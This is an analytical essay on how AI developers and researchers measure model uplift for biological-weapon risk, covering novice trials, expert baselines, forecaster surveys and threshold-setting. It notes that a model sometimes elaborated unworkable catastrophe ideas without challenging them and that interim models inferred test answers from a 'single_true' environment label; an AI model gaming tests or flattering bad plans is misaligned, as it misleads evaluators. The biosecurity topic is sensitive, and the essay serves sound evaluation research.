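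In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology tasks that are done on a computer ("in silico") and are useful for both good and harm ("dual-use"). The tasks came from eight sets, several of which developers use to test models. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding and design tasks. Most of them did one task, either with models or with only the internet.

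Here the models helped a lot. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The researchers' headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds.

The assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for the virologists. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for assisted novices.

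The experts could look things up but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no help from colleagues. Zhang's group wanted novices to have ample time and allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from working longer. The results on written questions also depend on only ten people. Most of those who answered them were paid staff rather than members of the public, and some participants in the study had experience testing models or writing prompts. The novices knew little biology, but they may have been better than most people at using a chatbot.

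Novices who used the models usually did worse than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the assisted novices' 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. A novice who always copied the best model's answer would have done much better, although a novice might not have known which model was best. People who can't judge a model's answers may also reject correct ones. More than four in five participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

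On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the assisted novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model. This might show that people and models can do better together than apart. But some participants found the questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early, so I would not use this result to support that idea.

The advantage disappeared on one long virology task, where people with models scored 53.4% and people without scored 58.2%. The researchers had given every participant the published paper that the task was based on, so a model had little to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. Still, it illustrates that the size of uplift depends as much on what the control group already has as on what the model can do.

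### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's trials fall between an exam and laboratory work, because participants write a plan but nobody carries it out. Anthropic compares people who have its model with people who have only the internet, which it considers the most accessible alternative. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme.

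In the trial for Claude Opus 4, the control group scored 25% on average, and people with the model scored 2.53 times as high, or about 63%. Anthropic had set a fivefold gain as the threshold for a significant increase in risk.

A model can reach the fivefold bar only if the control group scores 20% or less. If the control group scores 25%, even a perfect score is only four times as high, so any model would fall short of the bar, however dangerous it was, and falling short would not be evidence of safety.

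A ratio of scores also depends on how many easy marks the scheme contains. If Deloitte had added 20 marks to a 100-mark scheme for things everybody gets right, the control group would have scored 45 out of 120 and the model group about 83. The plans would be just as good as before, but the ratio would have fallen from 2.5 to 1.8. If we compare odds, as Zhang's group did, the original scores of 25% and 63% give a gain of about fivefold. None of these numbers is the correct one, so a developer that sets a threshold needs to choose a measure and check that the control group's likely score leaves room to reach the threshold.

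A better approach is to count the mistakes that would make a plan fail. Anthropic did this in a trial reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in biological weapons or defence against them, had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The procedure for this virus is difficult but already published. The marking scheme had 18 critical points, and an error on any one of them would make the whole procedure fail.

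| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than a control group of six who had only the internet. But even the best procedure had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable.

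A plan can get most critical points right and still be far from working. An average of 4.3 failures across 18 critical points is an error rate of about 24% per point. If errors were independent and equally likely at every point, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.76^18, or under 1%. At Anthropic's bar of 1.8 failures, it would be about 15%. Real errors probably cluster, with some people getting nearly everything right and others very little, so complete plans might be more common than this. Still, these low odds explain how a model can clearly improve people's work without anyone in a group of 12 succeeding.

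The model did about as well alone as with a PhD biologist in charge of it. The comparison is rough, with only five runs, but it suggests the biologists weren't catching many of the errors that mattered. The same model scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, two and a half times the average virologist's score. An evaluator who saw only that score would have expected the collaboration to go better.

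Anthropic also asked ten PhD biologists to plan a biological catastrophe with help from Mythos Preview, again over up to 16 hours. It would have considered even one plan notable if graders thought it was both credible and substantially improved by the model. No participant produced one, and the graders thought the results were similar to those from earlier models. They noticed that when a participant proposed an idea that couldn't work, the model sometimes developed it in detail instead of challenging it. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so the task was achievable for people with the right background.

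### Why expert answers may not help a beginner

Before a model sees a question on a written test, an expert has already noticed the problem, decided which details matter, described them in the right terms and left out the rest. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know that the colour of the liquid is worth mentioning. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much less well than 2026 models do.

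Photographs might have helped, but 40% of the people with access to models in the laboratory trial never uploaded one. This may not have hurt them, because neither uploading more images nor using the models more was associated with success at growing cells. However, people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit. Clear questions aren't always enough. The novices studied by Zhang's group had questions written by experts and still did worse than the models on most tests, so they were also having trouble using the answers.

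Experts can recognise many wrong answers that beginners mostly can't. Suppose a project requires ten decisions, and a model has a 20% chance of giving bad advice on each. An expert who catches three-quarters of the errors gets each decision right 95% of the time and all ten right 60% of the time. A beginner who catches none gets all ten right only 11% of the time. Both use the same model, which would score 80% on a test of those ten decisions. This also suggests that small improvements in accuracy could matter a lot to beginners. If the model gave bad advice only 5% of the time, the beginner's chance of getting all ten right would rise from 11% to 60%.

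Some of what a beginner needs is hard to convey in writing. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach skills like sterile technique better than text does. The participants with models seem to have noticed the models' limits. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

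Time may have been the tightest constraint. The 39 sessions totaled 156 hours, roughly four weeks of full-time work, and participants could not study between sessions. Beginners can recover from bad advice if they have time to see the result and try again. In the DNA assembly task, participants could send samples away and learn within a day whether the product was correct, but each new attempt took time they needed for other tasks. The attackers in Anthropic's 2025 threat scenario had up to a year. We can't tell from an eight-week trial whether, given a year, the model group would have turned its early progress into completed work or the control group would have caught up.

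In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately rather than as one project. They warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since more skilled users or better tools built around the models might achieve more.

### The models tested and the models since

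Hong's participants mostly used Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Zhang's participants used models of the same generation or slightly older, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When both groups published in February 2026, better models were already available, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several more generations.

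There is only indirect evidence of how much more the newer models would help. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the laboratory, and they think a new trial could find greater uplift. Better advice would plausibly have helped some of the 31 people with unworkable plans. But correct answers to old prompts show only that the advice has improved, not whether people could follow it.

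Anthropic's trials come closest to a series across model generations. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the average number of critical failures fell from 5.6 to 4.3, with a worse result for Opus 4.6 in between. That looks like slow progress, although the groups were small and the biologists using Opus 4.5 had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours. In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and judged that it had not reached the expert-level threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It believed that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The review group MCNAIR examined Anthropic's assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, and urged the company to expand its tests with human participants.

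Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the 2025 trial explains why such trials fall behind new models. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Money was less of a problem than finding people who could run the trial well. The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

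The post proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, and using the results to check what scores on the quicker written tests mean. A company would release a model based on the written tests and tighten its safeguards if the next trial showed more uplift than expected. This works only if the company can still change the safeguards after release and a few months of extra risk are tolerable. It would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't take back the copies.

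## Does beating the average expert indicate danger?

In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices got only modest help from models that outscored most virologists on a written test. That result fits an argument that beating the average expert is a poor sign of danger:

1. The tests cover only some of what a person needs to cause serious harm.
2. The average expert's score understates what experts can do, because of narrow specialisation, test conditions and disagreement with the answer key.
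3. A serious weapons project would rely on several experts who check one another.
4. So a model that beats the average expert gives less cause for alarm than one that matches the experts' consensus.

The argument is fairly strong when the attacker is a well-staffed team, but much weaker for a novice with nobody to ask, because an average expert's advice may be far better than anything else the novice can get.

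### What the tests leave out

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic. Its model combines six quantities: how many people have a given background, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share the authorities would still catch or stop, how many would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die if it did. A troubleshooting test provides evidence about the share who could make a virus, but little about the other five quantities.

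Righetti also separates three kinds of AI help that could lower the technical barriers. A model might identify a virus that could cause an epidemic, coach someone through the laboratory work, or help someone plan the operation and avoid getting caught. Troubleshooting is part of the coaching, so a model could beat every virologist at it and still be useless for the other two tasks.

The tests have gaps even within laboratory work. SecureBio excluded general molecular and cell biology, and some virology it judged too hazardous, from the Virology Capabilities Test. It also warns that the test does not measure hazard itself.

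A model can also be much better at the tested skills than at related ones. GPT-5.5 beat the average virologist, but OpenAI also gave it sets of five similar proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Only one protein in each set would, though the model didn't know that. It succeeded 0.4% of the time, even though a correct answer in any of four attempts counted as a success. OpenAI had set 50% as the level for concern. In a DNA design test, the model beat a freely available program about 14% of the time, against a threshold of 80%.

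OpenAI set a high bar for the protein test because errors compound in biological work, so one unreliable step can hold back a whole project. Suppose a project has ten steps, and someone using a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the first nine and a 5% chance at the tenth. The chance of completing all ten is 1.9%. A model that raised the success rate on each of the first nine steps to 99% would increase the overall chance only to 4.6%. An evaluator who tested only those nine steps would see near-perfect scores and badly overestimate the danger.

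The untested steps matter less if attackers can already manage them. Ho and Berg consider two common grounds for scepticism, that the work requires manual skill learned only through practice and that it requires a well-equipped laboratory. They point out that virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable facilities. Good advice might be all that such a person lacks.

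That may well be true of some people, but a test score can't show how many. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that evaluators need a sound account of how AI would increase the risk and a robust way to test it. It found the existing studies immature and often speculative. The evidence is better now, but specialists still rely heavily on judgement. In Pickover's September 2026 news report, *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus*, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson said that engineering pathogens with AI still takes quite technologically sophisticated people, though he expects the barriers to fall. His colleague Wendy Barclay thought the potential for harm would depend on how much scientists know about the virus in question, which limits both experts and models.

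However, gaps in the tests weaken every expert baseline. If a test omits half of what an attacker needs, it leaves that half unmeasured whether a model matches the expert consensus or beats the average expert. These gaps are a reason to doubt that either result shows danger, but not a reason to prefer the consensus baseline.

### Why the average expert scores so low

The average virologist scored 22.1% on SecureBio's test, but virologists must solve problems at work more often than that, or few of their experiments would succeed. At work they can examine the sample, repeat the experiment and ask colleagues. In SecureBio's account of the test, a virologist recalls doing this as a PhD student, showing pictures of cells and pages from a lab notebook to colleagues, some of whom had spent twenty years on variations of a single technique. On the test, each virologist worked from a written description,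 often with an image, got no credit for a partly correct answer, and had to match an answer key that a few other virologists had agreed on.

Narrow specialisation explains less of the experts' low score than the argument suggests. SecureBio's virologists answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, and still did badly. Specialisation could matter more on a broader test like TroubleshootingBench.

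Whether a model beats the average expert also depends heavily on the test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives the average expert's score as 79% on ProtocolQA in its original multiple-choice form, 60% on WMDP, and 38% on BioLP-bench, another protocol test. OpenAI's o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, just below the experts, but its 43.8% on the virology test was about twice the virologists' average. In April 2025, an evaluator could therefore have reported that o3 beat the average expert at laboratory troubleshooting or that it fell just short, depending on which of these two tests they chose.

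Comparing a model with the average expert on a written test probably favors the model, even though neither can examine the sample and both are graded against the same answer key. A language model normally works from text and images, whereas a virologist who has nothing else to go on loses much of what she usually relies on.

A more serious objection, from AI Frontiers, is that companies are starting to set their thresholds so high that real virologists, who have enough skill to cause significant harm, might count as "not concerning enough". If a person who scores 22% could be dangerous, it seems odd to treat a model as safe when it scores twice as high.

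A model's test score is weaker evidence that it could take a project from start to finish than the same score from a person. A virologist who scores 22% has usually also spent years at the bench, knows how to order materials, and can tell a healthy culture from a dying one. The test doesn't measure these abilities. People who have the tested skill tend to have them too, but a model may not.

However, the objection shows that an attacker doesn't need a brilliant troubleshooter. If someone with a virologist's practical skills can succeed while scoring 22%, modest advice may be enough for a person who learned those skills elsewhere. A developer that waits for the model to match a consensus of experts could miss the risk that person poses.

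### Can one model replace a panel?

The claim that serious projects rely on several experts is plausible for a well-funded team. Scientists ask one another for help even on routine work, and a group planning something new and dangerous would have more reason to ask. It is less clear that the group would need several *human* experts.

A single model covers many specialities. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight sets of questions covering molecular biology, genetics, cloning, virology and biosecurity. No virologist is a specialist in all the other fields. The best score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold between models released in late 2022 and those released by April 2025. SecureBio compares using a model to talking to hundreds of specialists, whose knowledge the model has picked up from scattered papers,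 forums and patents. A model that was only average in each field might therefore replace several specialists whom an attacker would otherwise need to recruit.

Comparing a model with one expert at a time hides the advantage of its breadth. But a panel of experts also catches mistakes, which it can do only if its members make different ones. If a team asks a model for a cloning plan and then asks the same model to check it, a misconception behind the plan may also affect the check. Even different models tend to make the same mistakes, as Zöller's group found in medicine. A model is therefore a better substitute for specialists the team lacks than for a colleague who disagrees with the team.

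People can also ask a model the same question many times for very little money. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right in seven attempts out of ten, and the other 40% right in only one attempt out of ten, usually making the same mistake. With one attempt at each question, it would score 46% on average. Taking the most common answer from many attempts would raise the score to about 60%. Further attempts wouldn't help, because the model's usual answer to the remaining questions is wrong.

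Someone who could test each suggestion would do much better. With ten attempts per question, at least one would almost certainly be right on the easier questions, and the chance on the harder ones would be about 65%, so the person could eventually solve about 86% of the problems. Repeated attempts help most when the results are easy to check. In programming, testing ten suggestions may take a few minutes. In a laboratory, each test uses time and materials, and a beginner may not know whether an experiment failed because of wrong advice or his own mistakes.

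The last objection is that a covert group can't easily convene a panel of experts, because anyone it approaches might refuse and go to the police. A lone attacker has no colleagues to consult. For both, the realistic alternative to the model is working without expert help, so comparing the model with a consensus of experts sets a standard that they had no prospect of meeting.

This objection limits the argument to attackers who have, or could recruit, several experts. People who can't assemble a panel often also lack equipment, money and practical experience. In those cases, these shortages are what keeps the risk down, and the developer should check whether the model helps overcome them.

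### What the attacker would otherwise have

Matching the consensus is usually harder than beating the average expert, so it is usually better evidence of ability. Whether it is also better evidence of danger depends on what the attacker has without the model.

In the study by Zhang's group, novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the virology test. An adviser that matched the average virologist's 22% would score more than four times as high, and one that scored half as well as the average virologist would still score about twice as high. The novice has no expert to consult instead, so it is little reassurance that the model falls short of a panel, or even of one good virologist.

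| Attacker | Available without the model | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Novice working alone | Search engine, textbooks, videos | Novices with the model against novices without it |
| Trained biologist working alone | Skill in one field | The model against that biologist outside her own field |
| Small covert group | One or two specialists, with gaps between them | The group's work with and without the model |
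| Well-funded team | Several specialists who can confer | The model against the top expert or the team, then the team with and without the model |

The last column does not include the average expert. The score is still a useful rough guide to whether the model knows enough to advise a beginner, but it doesn't directly measure what any of these attackers would gain.

Righetti's estimates show why the novice matters so much. He estimates that about 150,000 people have PhDs in laboratory biology and that 20% of them could make a virus. Another 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 1% of them could. He then considers AI systems that enable more of these graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also help with planning an attack. In that scenario, he thinks 40% of the PhDs could make a virus, raising their number from 30,000 to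 60,000, and 11% of the graduates could, raising theirs from 200,000 to 2.2 million.

Very few of those people would want to attack anyone. Even so, Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Six specialists and five forecasters who reviewed his work gave lower median estimates for both figures, 0.1% and 0.6%. These figures are all extremely uncertain, and Righetti's 90% range for the 1% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%.

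AI Frontiers makes a similar but stronger argument. It compares a few hundred virologists from top programmes with the hundreds of millions of people who can use a chatbot, and concludes that the risk rises by orders of magnitude. That would follow only if the chatbot gave ordinary users the virologists' skills. Hong and colleagues found a gap between computer-based tests and practical usefulness, which suggests that for most users it doesn't. Righetti's sevenfold increase is much smaller than the one AI Frontiers claims, even though it already assumes a substantial gain among graduates.

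Cybersecurity has a clear case of an unskilled person gaining from a model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. The agent only had to do what the criminal couldn't, so it hardly mattered whether it could have beaten the average security expert on an exam. But the agent also did most of the technical work itself. A chatbot that advises on biology leaves the beginner to do the work by hand, so the beginner will probably gain less from advice of the same quality.

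The argument therefore fails as a general claim, because a model that falls far short of the consensus can still be dangerous if it gives an attacker more than he would otherwise have. But the average expert's score is not a reliable threshold for danger. A novice might gain a great deal from a model that scores below it, or very little from one that scores above it, depending on whether he can use the advice.

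Developers often can't tell which kind of attacker they face. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, mentions five cases that Anthropic made public, in which people hid their locations and asked Claude for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. A request like that could come from a lone amateur or from someone with a team of colleagues, and a model might be a serious danger in the hands of one while adding almost nothing for the other.

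### When a model beats every expert

If the consensus is a better standard than the average for well-staffed attackers, would a model that passed it be dangerous? GPT-5.5 offers a partial test. In April 2026, SecureBio examined two pre-release versions of the model for OpenAI, with the filters on biological content switched off. On tests with fixed questions, the later version was the best or among the few best models SecureBio had tested, and it outscored every human expert.

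The results were less clear when the model had to carry out tasks. It did well on one set of tasks, ABC-Bench, but did not surpass models already on the market. On another, ABLE, it was about level with them once SecureBio corrected for refusals, but it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined whether the model could assist biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. The center found no sign of a broad increase in ability over a version of GPT-5 without the usual refusals, although GPT-5 was eight months older.

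In open conversations, the model planned experiments on the scale of an ambitious postdoctoral project and made sense of conflicting literature. It recognised high-risk requests and held back practical detail, but SecureBio hadn't systematically tested whether a determined user could get around this. SecureBio therefore still considered the model's ability to help *expert* attackers with sophisticated planning a critical concern.

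A model that beats every expert on a written test, or even gets a perfect score, isn't necessarily dangerous. But with such a score, a developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it doesn't know enough. The developer has to give another reason, such as poor performance on longer tasks, the difficulty of laboratory work, or effective safeguards.

Outscoring every individual is also different from outscoring a team. The best evidence on teams comes from a study of what specialists thought would follow if a model outscored one.

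### What forecasters thought a team-level model would mean

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a specified ability by early 2026. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

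| Group | Median annual risk | Median if AI matched the top team |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.7% |

The experts' estimate rose fivefold, from about one such epidemic in 330 years to one in 67. The superforecasters' estimate nearly doubled, although the institute describes their results as similar. Both groups thought a team-level score would raise the risk, but they disagreed considerably about how much.

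Most participants thought a model would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. The institute thinks models have probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

The survey doesn't support the conclusion that the risk is now 1.5%. Participants were estimating the risk in a world where models had advanced much faster than they expected, and such a world could be more dangerous in many ways unrelated to a virology test.

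As an invented example, suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI is advancing very quickly. She puts the annual risk at 2.1% if it is and 0.1% if it isn't, so her overall estimate is 0.3%. She also thinks a model would match the virologists by early 2026 with 42% probability if AI is advancing very quickly, but only 2% if it isn't. A match would raise her probability of very rapid progress from 10% to 70%, and her risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. In this example, the test result causes no harm and raises her risk estimate only because it is evidence of how quickly AI in general is advancing.

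If she later learns that a model has matched the team, she could also decide that the test was easier for models than she had thought. In that case, her 2% was much too low, and the result is weaker evidence of AI progress than she assumed. Several other abilities in the survey raised the experts' estimates by about as much as the virology score did, which gives some support to the idea that the experts saw each one as a sign of rapid progress generally. But they may instead have thought each ability was dangerous in itself.

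A second survey from the institute provides a rough check. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in connection with the laboratory trial. By then o3 had already matched the top team. Applying the first survey's answers to this new situation gives a median risk between 0.7% and 1.5%, but the median in the second survey was 0.3%.

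Part of the explanation may be that the second survey involved a different mix of people. Some participants may not have known about o3's result, and others may have thought that new safeguards had offset the danger. The first survey's experts did expect safeguards to lower the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, they put the risk at 1.25%, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against users who try to get around refusals and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

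After the participants in the second survey learned that the models had barely helped, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The superforecasters had come closest to predicting the trial's result. The virologists had been furthest off: their median forecast was that 40% of novices would succeed with a model, but only 5.2% did. The superforecasters' greater accuracy is a reason to give more weight to their smaller increase in the first survey, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

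The second survey also asked about hypothetical repeats of the trial. If 25% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without one, the median risk estimate rose to 0.7%. It reached 1.3% only if half of the novices succeeded. That estimate is close to what the first survey's experts had expected from a team-level test score. Participants thought such a high success rate was a long way off, with a median forecast that 7% of novices would succeed with models in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. But the first survey's participants had also thought models would not match the virologists until after 2030.

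## Why the threshold for stronger safeguards is hard to set

A developer can compare its model with human scores and forecasts, but it still has to decide which score calls for stronger safeguards. It can't work this out from data, because nobody has a record of past models, their scores and the harm each one led to. Developers have used other methods to set their thresholds, and OpenAI tried several in 2026 alone.

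### Four ways to choose a number

An evaluator can set the threshold at the experts' average score. The 2025 *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* report did this, using an averaged expert score of 41.3%. Readers can see where such a threshold comes from, and anyone can check it by testing more experts. But a small panel can't measure the average to a tenth of a point. Suppose 12 experts average 41.3%, and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The margin of error on the average is then roughly nine points, and a second panel could easily average 35% or 48%. If it averaged 48%, a model that scored 45% would be above the first panel's threshold but below the second's. Testing hundreds of experts would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't show that models become dangerous at that score.

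OpenAI uses a free program, Ledidi, as the reference point for a DNA design test. The model designs DNA sequences that should bind strongly to proteins that switch genes on and off, and OpenAI compares each design with one from Ledidi. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI set the threshold at winning 80% of these comparisons. Anyone can already download Ledidi, so a model that can't beat it adds little for someone who knows how to use the program.

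However, a win rate ignores the size of each win. A model that beat Ledidi slightly on 95% of tasks would pass while offering almost nothing new. One that won by a wide margin on only 10% of tasks would fail, even though a user could run it alongside Ledidi and keep the better design. The scores also come from a computer model, BPNet, which predicts how well each sequence will bind. In September, OpenAI announced that it was retiring the test, partly because it would become harder to tell whether a model had improved at biology or had learned to copy BPNet's mistakes.

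A developer can also watch for sudden jumps in scores instead of naming a dangerous score. OpenAI decided in advance that a 30% jump between models on a set of general biochemistry tests would call for further investigation. GPT-5.4 scored 30.97% and GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, an increase too small to trigger one. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

But the "30%" could mean percentage points or a relative increase. OpenAI presumably meant points, because it compared the gain of 1.35 percentage points directly with the 30%. A model would then have to go from about 31% to 61% in one release. If OpenAI meant a relative increase, a score of just over 40% would be enough. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 39.26% is far below the first threshold and just short of the second. On either reading, the rule could miss gradual gains, as could Anthropic's comparison in creative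 biology.

The remaining method is to ask experts what score would worry them. OpenAI did this for three of the four tests it now uses for the expert-level threshold.

### What GPT-6 Astra had to predict

The four novice-level tests consist of questions that people can answer. At the expert level, OpenAI instead gives the model some laboratory measurements and has it predict others. All four tests use proteins or viruses that OpenAI considers safe stand-ins for more dangerous work. None of Astra's scores reached the indicative threshold.

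| Test | What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function | How single changes affect a well-studied human protein | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | Which pairings of virus protein and animal receptor let a virus into a cell | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
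| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations appear next as a virus and its bacterial host's DNA evolve together | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Where OpenAI tested both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version with refusals removed, the table gives the better score. The helpful-only version did better on the last two tests but worse on the SHP2 test, where it scored 0.35.

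The scales differ too much for the gaps to be compared directly. A rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of the variants matches the true one, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.528 means Astra would put two randomly chosen variants in the right order about 68% of the time. The threshold corresponds to about 71%. A simple baseline using a public protein model scored 0.288, which corresponds to about 60%. Because Astra ranked 1,100 variants, its shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, it seems unlikely that a model becomes dangerous somewhere between 68% and 71%.

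On the SHP2 test, an R² of 0.40 means that Astra's squared errors were 40% smaller than if it had predicted the average result every time. To reach 0.60, it would have to cut its remaining squared error by a third. Negative log-likelihood is higher when a model gives a low probability to something that then happens. If OpenAI averages it over mutations and uses natural logarithms, Astra gave the mutations that occurred a typical probability of about one in 290,000, which is 24 times lower than the one in 12,000 at the threshold. The composite score can't be translated into similarly concrete terms.

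For the last three tests, OpenAI writes that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult" and calls its numbers preliminary. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the phage number it also used a statistical baseline built from past mutation patterns. OpenAI says the threshold for the AAV test comes from internal and external expert guidance.

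Fourteen experts are too few to set a threshold precisely. Suppose OpenAI had taken their median answer on the SHP2 test, and the answers were spread evenly from 0.35 to 0.85. The median would be 0.60, but the median among all comparable experts could plausibly lie anywhere between the fourth-lowest and fourth-highest answers, or from about 0.47 to 0.73. Astra scored below that whole range. A model that scored 0.55 would fall within it, and OpenAI would have to decide how to treat that model.

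A larger survey would narrow the range, but the experts might still all be wrong. They can't have seen a model with an R² of 0.60 help anyone design a pathogen, so they have little to base an answer on. Even the virologists who made forecasts about the 2025 laboratory trial greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model. The trial's result showed their error, but nobody will run the experiment needed to check the 14 experts' answers.

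OpenAI could still collect a conventional expert baseline for these tests. No biologist can rank 1,100 viral variants by eye, but a computational biologist could write a program to do it, as Astra does. Giving several of them the same data, software and time would show whether a score of 0.600 is routine for a specialist or better than any of them can manage. The comparison would give the 14 experts more evidence, though it would not show whether a model with that score is dangerous.

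### The bar that went from 50% to 30%

OpenAI has also retired the test in which GPT-5.5 almost never picked out the one protein in five that would bind to a target. In April, OpenAI had set the level for concern at 50% because errors compound from one step to the next. A five-step project succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵) if each step succeeds half the time, and about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if each step succeeds 90% of the time.

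This is a good reason to set a high threshold, but it doesn't justify setting it at 50%. A project with a 3% chance of working is still a poor bet, and it would need an 87% success rate at each step to have an even chance of finishing.

In the Astra card five months later, OpenAI wrote that it had used 30% as the threshold "in the past", based on a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists' judgement. It did not mention the 50%. A five-step task with a 30% chance of success at each step succeeds about once in 400 tries, so compounding errors can't be the reason for the 30% figure. The threshold for the Ledidi comparison rose instead, from 80% in April to 90% in September, and OpenAI also attributed the 90% to a survey of 20 experts.

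Neither change affected a decision. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right protein 7.6% of the time, and Astra never did. GPT-5.6 Sol won 13.7% of comparisons against Ledidi, and Astra won 11.27%. But an outsider trying to judge how close a model was to the threshold would have got different answers in April and September for reasons unrelated to the model.

The lower figure may even be the better one. The compounding calculation allows only one attempt at each step, but a team that can tell when a step has failed can try again. On average, such a team would need ten attempts to get through five steps with a 50% chance of success at each, and about 17 with a 30% chance. Seven extra attempts might take a well-funded group a few weeks. A group that can't check its work until the end can't retry just the failed step, so the original reasoning holds for that group. The right threshold therefore depends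 on which attackers the developer has in mind and what those attackers can test along the way.

The test had another weakness that no choice of bar could fix. Someone who knows that exactly one of the five proteins binds has a 20% chance of guessing which one. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, it counted a success if any of four attempts was right. At least one of four independent guesses will be right 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time, which is above both bars and takes no knowledge of biology. To prevent this, OpenAI had not told the model how many of the proteins bind, but some interim versions worked it out from a label in the test environment that included "single_true".

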